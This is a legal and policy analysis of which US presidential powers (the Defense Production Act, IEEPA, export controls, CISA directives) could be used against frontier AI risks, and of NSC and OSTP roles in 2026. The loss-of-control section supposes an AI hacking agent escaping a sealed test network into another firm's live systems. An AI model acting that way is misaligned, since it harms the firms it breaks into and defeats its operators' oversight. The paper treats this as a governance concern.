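# Presidential authority over frontier AI risks: existing powers, legal gaps, and new authorities for the NSC and OSTP

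## The NSC, OSTP and the sources of presidential power over AI

Presidential authority over frontier AI is the set of powers under the Constitution or a statute that a US president can use to learn about, restrict or stop the most capable AI models. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes for other purposes. *The White House*, a 2024 inventory by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, lists federal grants and contracts, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the possible sources of this authority. The DPA lets the president direct, fund and survey industry for national defense. IEEPA lets the president regulate transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency.

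Two White House bodies are well placed to help a president decide which power to use on a dangerous AI model. The National Security Council (NSC) advises on national security and coordinates the agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises on science and technology. Because of how American law assigns presidential power, neither can order a company to do anything.

### Frontier models and their dangers

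A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable that exist at a given time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Since June 2026 there has also been a narrower official term, "covered frontier models". Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns the decision about which models qualify to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The test is a classified benchmark of cyber capability, so a model that could help someone build a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

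Frontier AI poses three kinds of danger. One is misuse, and cyber attack is the form that drew the federal government's attention in 2026. On the day the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the chief executives of the largest banks. He called the model's capabilities a "step function change", according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, a mid-2026 guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. The worry is that an attacker could use a model to find an unknown flaw in the software that a bank or a rural hospital runs, and to write the code to exploit it, before anyone has a patch. Misuse could also mean a biological attack, in which someone makes a pathogen with a model's guidance. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects biology to have its own "Mythos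 moment" soon, though Horizon adds that many experts doubt it.

Another danger is theft of model weights. A foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee at an AI company to copy the weights out of a data center. The service could then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

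Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' control. For example, an AI agent that a company has set to practice hacking inside a sealed test network might escape and break into another firm's live systems. Officials were taking this kind of danger seriously by August 2026, when Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working out secret safety measures with AI companies. Lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

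Misuse, theft and loss of control would each call for different government action. If people are misusing a model, the government can restrict access to it. Stolen weights cannot be recalled, so they have to be secured before anyone takes them. If a system is out of control, someone may have to shut off the computers it runs on, possibly within hours.

### Where a president's power comes from

Some of the president's powers come directly from Article II of the Constitution: the executive power, command of the armed forces, the duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed", and the lead in foreign affairs. Their domestic reach is limited. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that few presidential orders rest on the Constitution alone, and domestic ones hardly ever do. President Harry Truman could desegregate the armed forces by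 order in 1948 largely because he was their commander in chief.

Most of the time the power comes from a statute. Richards uses the DPA as an example, and it shows the steps well:

- Congress grants the power, with conditions. The DPA lets the president require companies to put defense contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. The president may not use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met otherwise.
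- The president makes the finding. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Donald Trump found that meat and poultry met those criteria.
- The president passes the power on. Trump handed his DPA powers over food supply chains to the secretary of agriculture and directed the secretary to keep meat processors running.

Handing a statutory power to a department or agency in this way is called delegation. It matters because the official who signs the letter to a company is rarely the president. Congress can also give a power directly to a department head, and both of the main AI directives of June 2026 contain a standard clause that leaves such powers untouched. Whether the president can take a particular action therefore usually depends on which statute grants the power, what someone must find before using it, and who holds it now.

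Congress can also authorize a president's action after the fact. President Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by order in 1923, and it was unclear whether he had the authority to include land under water. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had cured any defect in that authority by passing the Alaska Statehood Act. Congress might similarly approve a presidential action on AI that had a doubtful legal basis, but a president could hardly rely on that.

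### What an executive order or a memorandum can do

An executive order is a written directive that the president signs. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute defines them, but nobody seriously disputes that presidents may issue them. Under a procedure President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which circulates it to interested agencies, and then to Justice Department lawyers, who check its form and legality. Richards notes that presidents have skipped these steps on important orders without legal consequence.

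A national security presidential memorandum, or NSPM, is the type of directive the current administration uses for national security decisions. It differs from an executive order mostly in form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. The government must publish executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, but it publishes memoranda there only when the president determines that they have "general applicability and legal effect". Part of a memorandum may also stay secret. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the main directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, provides for a classified annex. A list of the president's AI directives compiled from public documents will therefore be incomplete.

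A president can use either instrument to give the executive branch a wide range of instructions. In Executive Order 14409, Trump set deadlines, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The computer-crime statutes he cited already bound everyone, so the order changed prosecutors' priorities rather than the law.

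Neither instrument can create a new duty for a private company unless a law authorizes it. A rule that the public must follow or face a penalty is legislation, and the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. If a president ordered a developer to hand over a model for testing and the developer refused, government lawyers would have to tell a judge which statute or constitutional power the developer had defied, or they would lose. The same limit applies in foreign policy. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president's memorandum seeking to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice had no legal force, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power.

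The 2026 directives reflect this limit. The White House order cites the Constitution and the laws in general, but no particular statute, as the source of the president's power to issue it, and its pre-release review of models is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. This stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section, but not from using a power that another law already gives them. Within weeks, as Horizon recounts, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model.

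NSPM-11 likewise offers security partnerships to "willing" companies. Its binding requirements for companies work through contracts. Agencies must ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. A company can avoid these requirements by not selling to those agencies, though that may be expensive for a large supplier. The memorandum also calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that operators can monitor and correct it, but only for systems that national security agencies adopt. It sets no such standard for a model that a developer is still training or sells to the public.

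Directives are also easy to undo. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, and the next president can replace NSPM-11 by signing a new one.

### The steel seizure and Justice Jackson's three categories

The leading case on the limits of presidential power arose from a steel labor dispute during the Korean War. In late 1951, steelworkers and steel companies disagreed over a new contract. Federal mediation failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. Hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

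The government argued that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation, and that the president had inherent power to prevent it. The Supreme Court ruled against the government, with three justices dissenting. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion, available from FindLaw, holds that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the DPA, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis". In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes.

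Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by where Congress stands:

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its maximum, because it combines the office's own powers with everything Congress can grant. Anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
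- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where authority may be shared or uncertain. Long silence from Congress can help. The result is likely to turn on events more than on theory.
- The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the president keeps only those constitutional powers that Congress cannot touch.

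Truman's lawyers conceded that Congress had not authorized him to seize the steel mills. Jackson found that Congress had already passed three statutes on how the government could obtain plants or deal with work stoppages, and that Truman had used none of them. He therefore placed the seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest and concluded that it was unlawful.

Jackson's grouping is still the best available guide to an AI emergency, although he called it "somewhat over-simplified" and the Supreme Court said in 1981 that real cases fall along a spectrum. Suppose a president orders a developer to shut down a model. If the order rests on a statute, the dispute will be over whether the statute covers AI models, and the president starts with an advantage. If it rests on the Constitution alone, much may depend on where the threat comes from. Jackson would have given presidents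 the widest latitude to use force against the outside world, but not to turn it inward on a lawful economic dispute. That latitude would seem to cover a response to a foreign military attack that uses stolen model weights, but not an order to stop an American company from releasing a product.

A president facing a dangerous model will probably argue that the procedures Congress provided are too slow. Truman's lawyers made the same argument in the steel case and lost. The 1947 vote points to a further risk. If Congress debated and rejected a bill to create an emergency power over AI, a president might be in a weaker position than if nobody had proposed it.

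Congress cannot foresee every crisis, so a strict reading of its silence could leave the country without a lawful response to a new one. Jackson, who had advised a president himself, took this concern seriously. He answered that the framers knew about emergencies and also knew how readily they serve as a pretext. In his view, emergency powers are compatible with free government only if they are controlled by someone other than the executive who uses them.

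### The National Security Council

Congress created the NSC in the National Security Act of 1947. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lists its functions as advising the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy, assessing risks and commitments, and making recommendations. Congress also charged it with coordinating the response to foreign influence campaigns, "without assuming operational authority". None of these functions allows the council to issue a rule, inspect a company or impose a fine.

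The NSC's statutory members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and the director of the White House pandemic office. (The 2026 directives call the secretary of defense the secretary of war.) The president may add others. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), Trump added the attorney general, the secretary of the interior, the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. The list leaves out two officials who matter for AI policy, the director of OSTP and the secretary of commerce, whose department evaluates AI models and runs export controls. Neither attends by default, though the national security adviser can invite any senior official to a meeting.

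Committees below the council do most of its work. Policy coordination committees, which NSC staff chair, bring together officials at about assistant-secretary level. They prepare options for a committee of deputies and then for a committee of cabinet-level principals. Unresolved disputes go to the president. The national security adviser can have a new coordination committee set up without a new law.

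It is unclear whether the NSC staff can take on more work. The statute caps professional staff at 200, not counting support and administrative posts. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in May 2025 that the White House would cut a staff of 350 by about half and move many of the council's powers to the State and Defense departments. White House officials saw the NSC as bureaucratic and full of people who did not share the president's aims. In 2026, AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, criticized the results, citing less expertise, fewer interagency meetings, and a national security adviser, Marco Rubio, who is also secretary of state. As one example, it described how aviation officials shut down the airspace over El Paso because the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had deployed an anti-drone system without coordinating. Diplomats have a stake in this argument,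 but the NSC exists to prevent failures like the one in El Paso.

### The Office of Science and Technology Policy

The U.S. Congress created OSTP in the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976* (1976). The office has a director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and up to four associate directors. The director's primary function is to advise on the scientific and technological aspects of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government, including national security.

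Section 205(a)(7) of the act requires the director to give the president periodic reviews of federal statutes and regulations that affect research and development, including in the private sector, or that may hinder desirable innovation. Congress seems to have been thinking mainly of laws to cut back, since it asked for recommendations on their "elimination, reform, or updating", but the wording is broad enough to cover a law that a president could use to restrict an AI model. Under section 207(b), the director advises the NSC on science and technology at the NSC's request, which gives proposals for a joint NSC and OSTP working group a basis in statute.

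OSTP has limited power to obtain information. Section 208(b) authorizes agencies to give the director information but does not require them to. The director may draw on private organizations' information "with their consent". An OSTP official who wants to know what a new model can do must therefore ask the developer to share that information voluntarily or find an agency with stronger power to obtain it.

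### Who does what on AI security in 2026

The White House order and memorandum divide the work as follows. "Science adviser" refers to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a post that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, also holds.

| Body | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Forms the vulnerability clearinghouse; co-leads the cyber benchmark and voluntary review | Helps with the joint AI risk strategy |
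| NSA | Co-leads the benchmark and review; its director decides which models are covered | Builds partnerships with willing companies; co-writes the risk strategy and testing methods |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues binding cyber-defense directives to civilian agencies; co-leads the benchmark and review | No role by name; its parent department helps with the risk strategy |
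| Commerce | Advises on the benchmark and review through its standards institute | No role |
| Energy | No role | Develops AI for national security missions; helps plan secure computing |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the directives, clearinghouse, benchmark and review | Reviews the risk strategy and testing methods |
| Science adviser | Advises on the benchmark, the review and which models are covered | Co-writes the computing plan; reviews the risk strategy and testing methods |
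| National security adviser | Advises on the directives to civilian agencies | Reviews the risk strategy; receives reports of contract waivers |

The executive order never names the NSC, and Horizon's guide is right that it gives the council no role, but the guide leaves out the national security adviser. Section 2(c) requires the secretary of homeland security to consult the adviser on the cyber-defense directives, which also cover access to defensive tools for hospitals, banks and utilities. This role is modest, and section 3, on frontier models, gives the adviser none. The order mentions the science adviser, Kratsios, only in section 3, as one of those whom the lead agencies consult and one of those whom the NSA director consults about the threshold, though Horizon describes him as a consulted or reviewing party "across much of the EO".

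NSPM-11 also gives the science adviser a larger role than the national security adviser, which is odd for a national security memorandum. The science adviser has a part in seven of its tasks and the national security adviser in three. Horizon, drawing on press reports, says that the Office of the National Cyber Director led much of the executive order's drafting and that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to it. In 2026, then, the NSC had a smaller formal role in AI security than the science adviser, although it had the broadest mandate of any White House body for coordinating security policy. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

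People in the field disagree about whether those are the right leads. The NSA has some of the government's best technical cyber talent and can handle classified tests. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, preferably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models and already has voluntary agreements with the main developers. CAISI's mandate also covers biology, which the order's cyber benchmark omits. Capacity is also a concern. Horizon reports that CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and that the National Cyber Director has a staff of a few dozen.

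The formal organization chart may not accurately show who has what information. The White House finished the voluntary review framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the text. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Such an arrangement can bring test results to the president's advisers sooner, but it gives them no power over a developer that the Commerce Department did not already have.

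## How to map the powers a president already holds

Officials can map in advance which laws would let a president act on a dangerous AI model, so that lawyers don't have to work this out during an emergency. The map is a table with one row for each power, showing what has to happen before anyone can use it, who can use it and what it can achieve. Most of the work is legal research, but some is engineering, because an order to cut off a model's foreign users would be useless if the developer could not identify them.

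Two publications are good places to start. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, inventoried existing powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024). *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposes that OSTP and the NSC lead a permanent group to map those powers and keep the maps current. The study came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

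### Start with the action, then find the law

Officials who start with the actions the government might need to take will notice when no law authorizes one of them. A list of every statute that mentions emergencies, technology or defense would not reveal those gaps. The table covers seven possible actions, and most of the candidate laws come from the institute's inventory.

| Action | Where to look first | Main doubt |
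|---|---|---|
| Learn that a model has a dangerous capability | DPA surveys; industry studies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Past DPA surveys were one-time snapshots |
| Test the model | Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409; terms of federal contracts | A developer can decline both |
| Delay its release | Export controls; court orders under the biological and chemical weapons laws | Export controls generally exempt published software; nobody has used the weapons laws this way |
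| Limit who may use it | Export controls; IEEPA | Both depend on a foreign element |
| Protect the weights | Contract terms; federal review of foreign investments | Investment review covers buying into a company, not stealing from it |
| Redirect computing power | DPA powers to prioritize contracts and allocate resources | The scope of the allocation power is uncertain |
| Stop a running system | Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934; CISA directives | Nobody has used section 606(c) on AI; CISA's directives bind only agencies |

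### What to record about each power

Each candidate then needs eight entries:

- Trigger: Someone usually has to make a finding or declare an emergency first. IEEPA requires an emergency that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States, so it may not cover an accident at an American lab.
- Holder: This is the official who can sign the order today.
- Whom it binds: Some powers reach every company, some only federal contractors, and some only agencies.
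- What it can compel: A power to demand documents may not include a power to run tests on a model.
- Speed: The clock should run from the decision to the moment the recipient has to comply, including any notice period.
- Duration: Some orders expire, and so do some statutes.
- Review: A court, Congress or OMB may be able to block or undo the order. The entry should say who could sue and on what grounds.
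- Technical conditions: Certain facts must hold for the order to work. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because copies may already be anywhere.

The statute's text settles some of these entries but rarely all of them, because delegations are often in executive orders and regulations can narrow what a statute allows. Executive Order 13603, for example, gives six agencies the DPA's power to prioritize contracts, but the president must personally make the findings needed for DPA subsidies.

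Once the row is full, the drafters should test the power on paper. They can write the letter the agency would send about a hypothetical model, support its finding with evidence the government would realistically have, and have a lawyer argue the company's side against it. Engineers should check whether the company could comply with the letter by the deadline. If the letter fails either test, the drafters should correct the row before anyone relies on it.

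### The Institute for Law & AI's inventory

The institute began with a policy goal it called "AI Oversight," a regime in which the government tracks and licenses both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of frontier systems, and licenses their dissemination. It then looked for existing laws that might contribute to any part of this regime, deliberately erring on the side of including too many. The resulting eleven sections range from the Defense Production Act to copyright law and the rules on handling dangerous pathogens.

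The sections run from the most relevant and realistic powers to the most speculative. The DPA comes first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The weapons laws and the pathogen program come last. Each section opens with notes on which parts of oversight the power might serve and how likely the government is to use it. The institute gave the likelihoods in words such as "reasonably likely", because percentages would have suggested more confidence than it had.

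The ranking should be used with care because it places emergency powers third as a group, combining IEEPA, which presidents invoke often, with section 606(c), which the institute called unlikely to be used. The institute also declined to estimate whether any power would survive a lawsuit, because that would depend too much on how the government used it. That is reasonable for a general survey, but a president choosing between two powers would want that estimate most, so anyone making a working map has to attempt it for specific scenarios.

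The institute said existing powers could not provide full oversight. It wrote that a comprehensive licensing program for a transformative technology would almost certainly need new legislation, and that presidents should not normally create one without Congress. Companies can also avoid the individual powers in obvious ways, such as forgoing federal money to escape funding conditions.

But that verdict concerns a very demanding question. A president who wants to keep one model out of foreign hands for a month needs far less than a licensing regime, and one existing power may be enough.

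Parts of the inventory are now out of date:

- The institute marked both the DPA and IEEPA as already in use for AI. Both uses came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The IEEPA label was generous even in 2024, since the Commerce Department had only proposed the rule in question, which would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers.
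- The DPA's main powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later, according to Egan and colleagues. A map has to record the law's current status.
- The institute described export controls on models as possible in theory and expected new uses soon. It was right. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so this row now has a real precedent.

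The inventory also omits CISA's directives, because it lists oversight powers and the directives cannot be used to license or track AI development. Someone who started by asking which powers could stop a running system would have found them.

### How fast each kind of power works

Egan and colleagues argue that ordinary policymaking is too slow for AI. Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025 and received it 180 days later. In that time, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. Most of the figures below come from their study, but the last figure and the example of an interim rule come from the institute.

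| Instrument | Time it takes | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | More than a year for the CHIPS Act, which subsidized chip factories; just over a week for the CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law | Anyone Congress chooses |
| Ordinary rule | Typically two to three years from proposal to final rule, including a comment period that is typically 60 days | Everyone the statute covers |
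| Good-cause rule | Days to weeks once the agency has a text | Everyone the statute covers |
| Binding operational directive | Agencies get from a few days to a month to comply | Federal civilian agencies |
| Emergency directive | Agencies get hours or days to comply | Federal civilian agencies |
| "Is informed" letter | Same day: a letter to the chipmaker Nvidia took effect on August 26, 2022 | The company that receives it |

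The instruments that take effect fastest apply to the fewest people. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is informed" letter to tell a named company that a particular export now needs a license. The letter can take effect at once because it binds only that company. If three developers have models with the same dangerous capability, BIS has to send three letters or start writing a rule for all of them.

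Most rules take so long because of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. It normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take public comments, and then publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. An agency can shorten or skip these steps for "good cause", when following them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies do this in two main ways. A direct final rule takes effect unless someone objects, and a single adverse comment can be enough to stop it. Agencies can use one for fee schedules, but an AI company that wanted to release its model could simply object. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency may change it after taking comments. Critics say agencies have overused interim rules to push through controversial policies, and a developer that sued could make the same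 argument.

BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. Nvidia then modified two of its chips to fall outside the restriction and sold them there. On October 17, 2023, BIS announced an interim rule that covered the modified chips too and waived the 30-day wait. The rule took effect a few days later, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but a year had passed since the first restriction. A map that records only the legal waiting period will therefore understate how long the government takes to act, because officials also need time to notice the problem, agree on a response and write the rule.

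Congress can remove some of the delay in advance by statute, either by directing an agency to skip notice and comment on a particular subject or by setting a deadline for finishing a rule. In court, such a statute is a much stronger defense than the agency's own finding of good cause.

### A completed row: CISA's emergency directives

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets CISA order federal civilian agencies to secure their computer systems. CISA issues binding operational directives for broad weaknesses and emergency directives for active threats. It does so regularly, so officials can check most of the entries on these powers against practice as well as the statute.

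| Entry | Emergency directives |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that represents a substantial threat to an agency's information security |
| Holder | The secretary of homeland security by statute; CISA by delegation |
| Whom it binds | Federal civilian executive agencies, including systems that companies run for them; not national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks |
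| What it can compel | Inventories, software updates, collection of forensic data, disconnection of equipment, by the least intrusive means possible |
| Speed | Hours to days |
| Duration | The "shortest period practicable", though some have lasted for years |
| Review | Homeland Security must report to Congress on its use of the power by February 1 each year |
| Technical conditions | Agencies can find the affected systems, and can either fix them or disconnect them |

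One example is Emergency Directive 26-03, which CISA issued on February 25, 2026, because hackers were exploiting Cisco products that manage traffic across large networks. As MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026) reported, agencies had until 11:59 p.m. on February 26 to submit an inventory of affected systems and until 5 p.m. on February 27 to install Cisco's updates. Two weeks later, CISA (2026) added required actions and another reporting requirement. The inventory came first because an agency cannot patch a product without knowing where it is running. An order about an AI model that many offices had adopted separately would need an inventory first for the same reason.

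CISA can order agencies to do more than install updates. In 2024 it gave agencies two days to disconnect a widely used remote-access product after the manufacturer disclosed a critical flaw. According to CISA, Emergency Directive 25-03 required agencies to collect forensic data from certain Cisco security devices and disconnect those that Cisco no longer supported.

The effect of an emergency directive on private companies varies. On February 25, FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for government use, emailed every cloud provider in its marketplace. Its *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) said the providers had to act so that agencies would have the information they needed. WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), an alert from the water sector's information-sharing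 center, said that only civilian agencies had to comply but urged water utilities to follow the same steps.

If an AI agent were threatening agency networks, CISA could probably order civilian agencies to disconnect it, because the trigger for the power does not depend on what kind of software is causing the threat. But the developer could keep selling the same agent to banks and hospitals. In a map of ways to stop a running system, this power therefore covers only the government's own use.

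Congress gave the power to issue these directives to the secretary of homeland security, so a president who wants one instructs the secretary, as Trump did in Executive Order 14409. The order allowed 30 days, but CISA took only eight days to issue Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which covers which software flaws agencies must fix first. That speed suggests that CISA's staff had already been drafting it. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked the directive to AI, which is increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time available to fix them.

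The map should also include the limits of binding operational directives. They do not bind contractors directly. The law firm Wiley's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), explains that CISA told agencies to review their contracts instead. Enforcement can also be weak. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that under an earlier directive, agencies had to report whether they had fixed the listed flaws but faced no penalty for missing the deadlines. Under *44 USC 3553*, the OMB director can also revise or repeal a binding operational directive.

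### Who would keep the map

Egan and colleagues at CNAS want OSTP and the NSC to convene and oversee a permanent interagency group on AI and national security, working closely with CAISI. The group would include intelligence, defense, law enforcement and regulatory agencies. They base their argument partly on the September 11 commission's conclusion that the government already had the intelligence to anticipate the attacks, but that different agencies held different pieces. Strict "need-to-know" rules could leave the pieces of a warning about an AI model spread across agencies in the same way. A council of agencies' chief AI officers already exists, but it deals with how the government adopts AI, and Egan and colleagues think national security policy takes different expertise.

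The proposed model is the Cyber Response Group, which a presidential memorandum established in 2016. The group brings senior officials from the national security agencies together regularly, even when there is no crisis, to develop policy, hear from the federal cybersecurity centers and settle disputes between agencies. In a serious incident, it can step up coordination and set up a separate group to run the operational response. It did so in 2020 after the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers got into federal agencies through a tampered software update. Under this arrangement, officials already know one another, and know who can do what, when something goes wrong.

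The comparison is limited because the Cyber Response Group coordinates agencies that already have strong powers over government networks, while an AI group would often find that no agency had the power it needed. Having a standing group also doesn't ensure that plans stay up to date. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, the year it created the Cyber Response Group, and didn't substantially revise it for eight years. A draft update appeared in late 2024 but was still not final in November 2025.

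The group would mainly produce what the CNAS study calls policy playbooks. Each would set out the powers available against a particular AI risk and who must be told about the risk, in what order. The playbooks would draw on CAISI's evaluations and could include classified or commercially sensitive information. They would be separate from CISA's incident response playbooks, which cover how agencies contain an attack on their systems. The study acknowledges that parts of the government may already be doing some of this work, and argues for bringing it together in one place.

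OSTP would also work with CAISI and other agencies to plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. The plan would assess which existing powers could support such a mandate, whether the DPA was the best of them, and whether Congress would have to add more. It would also consider incentives, such as protecting companies from liability for what they share. Under the proposed testing system, developers could not deploy a model with dangerous dual-use capabilities until they had shown that its safeguards were adequate. This would come close to licensing, and Executive Order 14409 rules out using its own section on frontier models as the legal basis for that, so OSTP would have to find another law or ask Congress for one.

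The proposal does not define failure, so officials could argue indefinitely about whether the voluntary system was still working. The Congressional Research Service lists ways the 2026 review might leave gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. An administration could test for failure by measuring each of these, for example by counting the major releases that skipped the review.

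The group would also report to Congress, quarterly at first and more often if risks grew. Each report would cover the state of AI, what agencies were doing about it, the remaining risk and any new powers they needed. Congress could name events that would require a fuller report. Parts of the reports could be classified, with a public version for outside researchers. Egan and colleagues expect better-informed legislators to act faster in an emergency.

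Asking Congress for a new power carries a legal risk that the CNAS study does not discuss. A report that made such a request would amount to an admission that the president lacked the power. If Congress refused, a company could cite both the admission and the refusal in court, much as the 1947 vote counted against Truman in the steel case. The lawyers who draft the reports should therefore write them with the expectation that a judge will read them.

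In October 2026, Trump created an AI task force, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Neither OSTP's director nor the national security adviser is on that list. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

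*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the task force would work for 120 days and might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. The task force has to reconcile officials who favor some oversight with others who fear slowing the industry down. It could still produce a map of the president's existing powers, which it would need to divide regulation sensibly. But someone else would have to keep the map current after the 120 days.

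### How such maps fail

The most common mistake is probably listing a statute without checking what it covers. Section 606(c), for example, covers devices that emit certain radio frequencies and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Read literally, that description may include servers, so a president might be able to use the section to shut down data centers, but none has tried that argument.

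Even specialists can easily mistake which body has been delegated a task. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks under Executive Order 14409 gives the NSC a part in CISA's directives, but the order names only the national security adviser. The same list leaves the Treasury out of the cyber benchmark, which the order requires it to develop jointly with the NSA and CISA. Practice can also differ from the text. The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role in the voluntary reviews, but Curi reported in October that Commerce was managing them and had already handled top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

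Some maps of presidential powers leave out legal review. In the 1990s the government used export rules to stop people from publishing encryption software, and courts struck the rules down as unconstitutional restraints on speech. A developer would probably raise the same objection to an order against publishing model weights. The institute thinks the government's case would be stronger for weights, because they instruct a computer and no human can read them, but it considers the question open. The map's entry for the power to issue such an order should give both arguments, so that a president knows about the likely legal challenge before signing.

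Outsiders also face the difficulty that some entries are secret. In October, Conner (2026) explained in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework for the voluntary reviews was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to it. A think tank or congressional office can mark those entries as unknown, which is better than guessing because readers tend to assume that a full table is finished.

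Even an accurate map becomes outdated, so each row needs a date, a named official responsible for it, and a list of events that should prompt a new check, such as a court ruling or a statute expiring. CISA's directives show how quickly this can happen. In January 2026 the agency retired ten emergency directives from 2019 to 2024, the most it had ever retired at once, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026). Agencies had either finished the required work or, as ExecutiveGov noted, now had to do it under a broader directive, 22-01. CISA reworked that directive too in June, so a row on federal patching rules completed in February would have been out of date by mid-June.

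## Powers to demand information and test models

The federal government can require AI developers to answer questions, mainly under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress has renewed only until December 11, 2026. No law clearly lets the government test a model before its release, so officials need the developer's consent. Since June 2026 they have sought it through a voluntary review whose terms the White House has not published.

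| Route | What the government gets | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 | Reports and records; possibly inspection of a model | A court can order it to comply; willful refusal is a crime |
| Cloud customer-identity rule (proposed in 2024) | Names of foreign customers and notice of their large training runs | Penalties under IEEPA, but only once a rule is final |
| FTC industry study | Written answers about business practices | A court order and daily fines |
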